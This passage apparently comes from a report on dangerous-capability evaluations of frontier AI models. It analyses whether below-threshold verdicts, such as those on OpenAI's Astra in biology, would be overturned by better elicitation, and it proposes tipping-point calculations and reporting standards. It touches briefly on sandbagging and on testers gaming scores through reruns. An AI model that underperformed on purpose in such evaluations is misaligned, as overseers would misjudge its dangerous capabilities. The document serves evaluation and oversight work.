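OpenAI also concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not reach the Critical level in biology, which concerns helping experts create novel threats. Here it published a threshold for each of four tests and reasoned that the model did not need to be treated as Critical because none of the results crossed its threshold.

The scores measure how well the model's predictions match laboratory results, not how often it succeeds, so the binomial formulas don't apply. The tipping gap can still be calculated by subtraction. For three tests, OpenAI also reports results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which give a rough measure of how much refusals lowered the score.

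| What the model predicts | Threshold | Best score | Gap | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells package successfully | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.072 | Not given |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 worse |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.03 better |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 3.18 | 0.55 better |

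On the last three tests, the remaining gap is several times larger than any gain from the helpful-only version. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain these results, though better tools or fine-tuning might still close the gap.

The virus-shell test is the closest to its threshold. The model made predictions for 1,100 sequences, and a standard approximation for rank correlations puts the upper limit at about 0.56, only 0.04 below the threshold. If crossing one threshold were enough to change the conclusion, this test would determine the tipping point for the whole category. OpenAI doesn't say whether one is enough. For the lower High level, it acted after three of four tests exceeded their thresholds.

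Astra's predecessor scored 0.529 on the same test, almost exactly the same as Astra. General improvements in the model may not help with this task, or the test conditions may have limited both models. Astra had Python, web search and 5,000 labelled examples, but its local computing environment had no graphics processors. A well-equipped laboratory would have them, and could use them to train a more powerful specialised model on the examples. Repeating the test with graphics processors would show whether they close the gap of 0.072.

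The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and for three of the tests it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. Lowering the virus-shell threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 would put it inside the margin of error.

### A large gap on a weak test

In the same document, OpenAI reported two older Critical biology tests for the last time, and for one of them it gave all the figures needed for the calculation. In that test, Astra had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to particular proteins. Its designs beat those of a freely available program in 62 of 550 tasks (11.27%), and the threshold was 90%.

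The Wilson upper limit is 13.7%, so the tipping gap is 76 points. The tasks cover 11 proteins, with 50 starting sequences each. Even if all 50 results for each protein were the same, the upper limit would rise only to about 35%.

No realistic improvement in elicitation would close such a gap, but OpenAI is retiring the test. The test scores designs using another AI model's predictions of whether they will bind, so nobody knows whether a high-scoring design would work in a laboratory.

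The other retiring test gave Astra five candidate proteins, one of which bound to the target. Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor and a threshold of 30%. If a correct answer meant naming the one true binder, picking a candidate at random would have scored about 20%. A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the answer format or the elicitation more than a lack of knowledge. Refusals probably weren't the cause, because the helpful-only version also scored 0.0%.

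### A published score that did tip

In one of OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology, accounting for a known elicitation fault reversed the result. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge (63.33%), ten fewer than the 80% threshold required. Sixteen of the failures were refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and counting those as successes raised the score to 90%.

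That is the worst case, but a milder assumption leads to the same conclusion. If Astra had done as well on those 16 questions as on the other 44, it would have scored 86%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, takes this approach, leaving refused questions out of its scores.

On a test of troubleshooting published laboratory procedures, Astra answered 49 of 108 questions correctly, or 45.37%, with refusals counted as successes. The exact upper confidence limit is 53.7%, just below the 54% threshold, and one more correct answer would have pushed it above. This result does not affect Astra's classification, because OpenAI already treats Astra as High in biology. The figures are therefore more complete for a threshold OpenAI treats as reached than for the self-improvement threshold it says Astra did not reach.

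### What other developers publish

Many below-threshold findings don't include a success rate from which to start the analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, a biology threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent. Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", but we can't calculate from that phrase how large an elicitation gap would overturn the finding.

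Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to work through research scenarios. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks how high a score would have put the model over the threshold.

Teams in the same exercise reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes at least partly to the product and its tools rather than to the model's ability. These possible elicitation faults resemble the broken tools in the invented example. But without a threshold on the feasibility scale, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate whether fixing them could have changed the verdict.

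Outside evaluators also sometimes give only a judgement. METR (2026) thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research, but says it is uncertain. Its observations came from access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and its conclusion is not based on a success rate and a numerical threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives exact counts for two sets of hacking tasks. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set and 0 of 13 in a newer set. For the newer set, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 20.6%. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had met an early-warning threshold but not the capability threshold, which it defines by the expected harm from cyberattacks. That definition doesn't correspond to any success rate, so we can't subtract 20.6% from a threshold to find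 how large an elicitation gap would overturn the conclusion. Google DeepMind also applies a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests, but the report does not give its size.

### What outside readers can reconstruct

The nine developer documents in Kaur's preliminary review gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one yes-or-no harm rate. None reported the correlation between related results. The review concerns harm rates, so it does not show that developers report capability tests as badly.

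Outside readers can't calculate an upper limit without these counts. They can sometimes work them out from a percentage, as with Astra's 32 of 41 bugs, but only if the developer gives the number of tasks and rounds the percentage only slightly. If OpenAI had rounded the DNA result to 11%, the number of successes could have been anything from 58 to 63. Readers also can't work out the number of attempts, the token budget or the threshold this way.

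Kaur argues that when developers run an evaluation, they already have the data needed to interpret a negative result. For Astra's debugging test, publishing the threshold alone would show whether one more bug or nine would have raised the score to it.

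## Reporting the result and deciding what to do

Outside readers could check a below-threshold verdict with a report of about a dozen entries. Testers can write half of the entries before running the test, and readers have good reason to distrust those entries if they first appear afterwards.

### What to fix before the test

Testers should record five choices in a dated plan:

- *The threshold*, as a success rate on a named set of tasks with a stated number of attempts.
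- *The decision rule*, including the method for calculating the confidence limit.
- *The scale* on which they will judge the tipping point: additive gap, sensitivity or odds ratio.
- *The target elicitation*, meaning the attacker, the attacker's budget and tools, and how long the verdict has to last.
- *The largest gap they consider plausible*, with the evidence for it. One workable definition is the gap that they think the real one has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

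METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a hacking threshold specific enough to give a tipping factor. A model reaches the threshold when it can solve, half the time, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR offers this as sample wording and does not recommend the level. The tipping factor is eight hours divided by the model's time horizon on such challenges.

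A written plan matters most when a model is close to the threshold. In an example protocol for testing models that act on their own, METR (2024) warns that developers whose model crosses a threshold may face intense pressure to build a new test that gives the result they want. But METR also expects that developers whose model crosses an early threshold should often pause and build a better test. The plan should therefore name who can change the test once results are in, and commit the testers to publishing the old results alongside the new ones.

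### What to publish afterwards

After the test, the testers add the counts, the upper limit, the tipping point, the unresolved failures and the evidence about the likely size of the gap to the entry. The completed entry below is for the invented example, and its target elicitation, costs and gap estimates are also invented.

| Stage | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Threshold | 30% of tasks solved, one attempt each |
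| Before | Decision rule | "Below" if the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit is under 30% |
| Before | Scale | Additive gap, measured from the upper limit |
| Before | Target elicitation | Attacker with 10 times the test's token budget and the best public tools, for one year |
| Before | Largest plausible gap | 15 points |
| Before | Relative cost of mistakes | Wrongly accepting "below" is 10 times as costly as wrongly rejecting it |
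| After | Result | 12 of 100 independent tasks; upper limit 18.4% |
| After | Tipping point | 11.6 points (sensitivity 0.61, odds ratio 1.90) |
| After | Unresolved failures | 38 of 88; 11 successes among them would reverse the verdict |
| After | Comparison evidence | Published gains suggest about 8 points, with a 90% range of 1 to 15; a positive control solved 17 of 20 tasks |
| After | Chance that the gap exceeds the tipping point | 20% |
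| After | Decision | Do not accept yet; extend the unresolved runs |

The positive control supports the verdict, but it is an older model, and the published gains suggest the gap could be as large as 15 points. Publishing both comparisons lets readers see that the testers gave more weight to the published gains, and disagree with that choice.

### Why there is no universal cut-off

No single cut-off, such as a tipping gap above 10 points, can establish that a verdict is robust. The gap that a verdict needs to withstand depends on the test, how thoroughly the testers elicited the model, and how serious a mistake would be. For example, larger token budgets added an average of 0.3 points on HealthBench and 11.7 on FrontierMath, so a tipping gap of 11.6 points is ample on a test like HealthBench but slightly too small on one like FrontierMath. As with E-values, writers given a cut-off would also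 be tempted to quote the number without comparing it with the gains that better elicitation could produce.

Without a cut-off, though, writers have more freedom to choose a flattering comparison. Someone could truthfully write that overturning the invented score would take an 18-point gap, 60 times what longer runs added on SWE-Bench Pro, and that a positive control solved 85% of its 20 tasks. But the 18-point figure ignores sampling error, the longer SWE-Bench Pro runs had less than double the budget, and 20 tasks is a small sample. A critic could be equally selective and point out that 11.6 points is less than half the largest difference Starace found between scaffolds.

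A reviewer can catch most of this with five checks:

- *Compare the report with the dated plan.* The testers should explain any change to the threshold, rule, scale or list of comparison studies.
- *Recalculate the tipping point* from the published counts, on all three scales.
- *Search for larger gains that the report left out*, especially on similar tasks.
- *Read a random sample of the resolved failures.* If a reviewer reads 20 of the 50 in the invented example and agrees with every classification, the testers probably misclassified no more than five of the 50.
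- *Check how exclusions and reruns changed the score.* METR treats a significantly lower score after testers remove or redo runs as evidence of gaming.

METR also wants testers to write a short explanation of why each failed run failed, which would make the reviewer's reading much faster.

### From a probability to a decision

In the invented example, the largest plausible gap is 15 points and the tipping gap is 11.6, so the verdict is fragile. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the verdict and go ahead without the stronger safeguards, or reject it and treat the model as if it had reached the threshold.

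Let p be the chance that the elicitation gap exceeds the tipping point, and let k be the cost of wrongly accepting the verdict divided by the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If a wrong rejection costs 1 unit:

expected cost of accepting = p × k

expected cost of rejecting = 1 − p

Accepting is cheaper when p × k is less than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

p < 1 ÷ (k + 1)

If wrongly accepting the verdict is 10 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the testers should accept it only if p, the probability that it is wrong, is below 1/11, or about 9%. In the example p is 20%. If wrongly rejecting the verdict is a loss of 1 unit, accepting has an expected loss of 2 units and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.8, so the testers should not accept it. If wrongly accepting it were 100 times as bad, p would have to be below about 1%.

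### Where the 20% could come from

One source is a count of similar cases. Suppose the testers find ten studies of comparable models and tasks, and better elicitation added more than 11.6 points in two of them. That gives an estimate of 20%, but with only ten studies, the 90% confidence interval runs from 4% to 51%.

The testers could also start from a best guess and a range. If they expect a gap of 8 points, are 90% sure it lies between 1 and 15, and assume a bell curve, the chance of a gap above 11.6 points is again about 20%. Or they could ask several elicitation specialists outside the team for separate estimates and take the median.

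The 20% estimate is imprecise. The ten studies are not a random sample, researchers may be more likely to publish large gains than small ones, and the bell curve is only a convenient assumption. But the decision depends only on whether the true chance is above or below 9%. Someone who wants to accept the verdict has to argue that the chance is less than half the estimate, or that wrongly accepting the verdict would be less than 4 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The count from the ten studies can't settle whether the chance is below 9%, because its interval includes 9%. A developer who accepts the verdict with these stakes is acting as if the chance were below 9%, even if they decline to give a number.

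Testers can also check their estimates. METR suggests having another team try to improve the model's performance, and later comparing the model's actual performance with the projection. If the estimates are accurate, about one in five of the verdicts given a 20% chance of reversal should turn out to be wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that p and k have to describe the same mistake. If the gap is above 11.6 points, the testers can no longer report "below" with 95% confidence, but the model's true success rate may still be under 30%. The calculation above treats accepting a verdict as a mistake whenever the target elicitation would have reversed it. If k instead described the harm from releasing a model whose true rate is 30% or higher, p should be the chance that the rate is that high. Given the bell curve above and the sampling error in the test, that chance is only about 3%, and the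 testers could accept the verdict. The first definition is stricter and fits a rule that makes the developer prove the model is below the threshold, which is the purpose of using an upper confidence limit. The plan should state which definition applies, because the choice can change the decision.

### What to do with a fragile verdict

Testers who can't accept a verdict have five options, and can combine them.

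The testers can elicit further by rerunning the tasks with better tools and larger budgets, which replaces their estimate of the gap with a measurement. If a developer's team spends a month on elicitation without much improvement, METR considers that moderately good evidence that other people would probably need a large effort to get huge gains, although the team might have missed a simple trick.

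*Investigate the failures.* In the invented example, the testers can extend the 38 unresolved runs until the results settle the verdict either way.

The testers could add trials. If the model solved 30 of 250 independent tasks, also 12%, the tipping gap would rise to 14.2 points. On the same bell curve, the chance of a larger gap would fall to about 7%, and the testers could accept the verdict. Adding trials works only if the likely gap is well below 18 points.

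METR's protocol covers the related case in which a 95% confidence interval includes the threshold. Testers either keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval is below the threshold or treat the model as above it. If they rerun the tasks, they have to correct for stopping early, because stopping at the first favourable result would make them report "below" too often. METR doubts that much narrower intervals are worth the effort, since most of the uncertainty is probably about whether the threshold is in the right place.

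*Applying the safeguards anyway* is the most wasteful option if the model is in fact below the threshold, but it protects people while the testers gather evidence.

The testers could make the verdict conditional by reporting that the model is below 30% provided that better elicitation adds less than 11.6 points, much as they might state that a verdict assumes no sandbagging. This is accurate and takes little work, but the developer still has to decide whether to act on the verdict. If it releases the model without the safeguards, it has accepted the verdict, whatever conditions were published.

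The testers can also use the expected costs to decide how much to spend on finding out more. Rejecting the verdict now has an expected cost of 0.8 units, which perfect information would remove. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 million, that information would be worth up to $800,000. Rerunning all 100 tasks would cost about $1,000 at AISI's March 2026 prices, so it is worth doing even if it resolves only part of the uncertainty.

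### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI applied safeguards before it had finished assessing Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and was still testing the model. It introduced stricter security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

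On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

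If OpenAI had waited for a settled verdict, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. Astra could also have turned out to be below the threshold, in which case a wrong rejection would have caused a needless delay. The case shows that a large developer can act on an unresolved verdict, though one case can't show that the policy is right on average.

OpenAI did not say how likely Critical capability has to be before it takes these steps. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any model, because no test reduces the chance to zero. In practice, a developer must have some limit in mind, like the 9% in the invented example, and outside readers could judge its decisions better if it published that limit.

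### Fixed margins and tipping points

Developers more often allow for error with a safety margin, acting once a result comes within a fixed distance of the threshold. A margin and a tipping point use the same arithmetic, so the invented result, with its tipping gap of 11.6 points, would pass a 10-point margin but fail a 15-point one. A margin is harder to manipulate because the developer chooses it before the test, while the tipping point comes from the result. But a reader who learns only that a result passed can't tell whether it had 1 point to spare or 20. Testers can get the benefits of both by using the largest plausible gap as the margin and publishing the tipping point beside it.

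METR's protocol adjusts the score instead of the threshold. Testers add the improvement they expect from further elicitation or training, then compare the total with the threshold. METR's elicitation guidelines also ask testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. These declarations make someone accountable for the judgement. If testers also reported a tipping point, readers would know how wrong the projection could be before the verdict changed.

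When a model is very far below a threshold, the exact size of the elicitation gap can be unimportant. In 2024, METR thought that a model with a time horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if its developer used four times as much training compute for the next version. The best models have since passed one hour, so this reasoning no longer applies to them.

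### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels, mainly to allow for progress over time, because a model that crosses one might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. To deal with under-elicitation, Google tries to test models with the scaffolds and computing budgets that real systems are likely to use.

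A margin large enough to cover expected progress may be too small to cover an elicitation gap as well. Suppose a developer expects a model's score to rise by 6 points before the next assessment and also expects an elicitation gap of 8 points. A 10-point margin would cover either one but not the 14-point total.

The framework does not give the size of the margin. Google may run its tests more often or move an alert threshold if progress makes the margin inadequate. It may also move the threshold after a model crosses it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Moving it then is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but a reviewer should examine the change because it was made after seeing the result.

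Google says its evaluations need to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it does when assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try harder than its own staff. For AI research, it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. OpenAI could use the same kind of evidence to check its verdict on Astra's ability to improve AI, since its researchers use its models every day.

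The April 2026 version also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) describes these as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level is an additional threshold with its own safeguards, so weak elicitation can hide that a model has reached it, just as with a critical level.

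### What the EU and company frameworks require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a tipping point. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models, is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign it agree to:

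- define measurable levels of risk in a framework that they complete at least two weeks before releasing a model;
- use elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do, and minimise the risk of sandbagging;
- apply a safety margin that takes account of under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past;
- report the details of that margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold;
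- update the report if, for instance, further training, new tools or more computing power materially changes what the model can do.

A developer could use a tipping point to state precisely when its justification no longer holds. For the invented model, that would be when better elicitation adds 11.6 points or more. However, the Code does not require a number or set a minimum margin, so the developer might write only that "much better elicitation" could change its conclusion.

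The Code also gives the AI Office some ways to check a verdict. Developers must describe how they elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented example, about two of five random runs would be unresolved failures. That is too few to check how the testers classified the rest, but the AI Office can ask for more. Evaluation teams must also have enough time and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer sends its report to the AI Office, so the public may never see these details.

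Public documents on elicitation vary widely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code's elicitation requirements. These practices include flexible token limits in hacking tests.

The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on how well they justify the claim that their elicitation is thorough enough to match real attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%. According to the review, Anthropic and Microsoft recognised that elicitation should match realistic attackers but gave no quantitative details. The review also scored whether each framework explains how later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, affect the assessment. No company scored above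 50% on this, and seven scored 10% or less.

These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks. According to the review, a company may do more than its framework describes, or fail to do what it promises. For example, OpenAI has the highest score, but its text on Astra's debugging test left out the target elicitation and the token budget.
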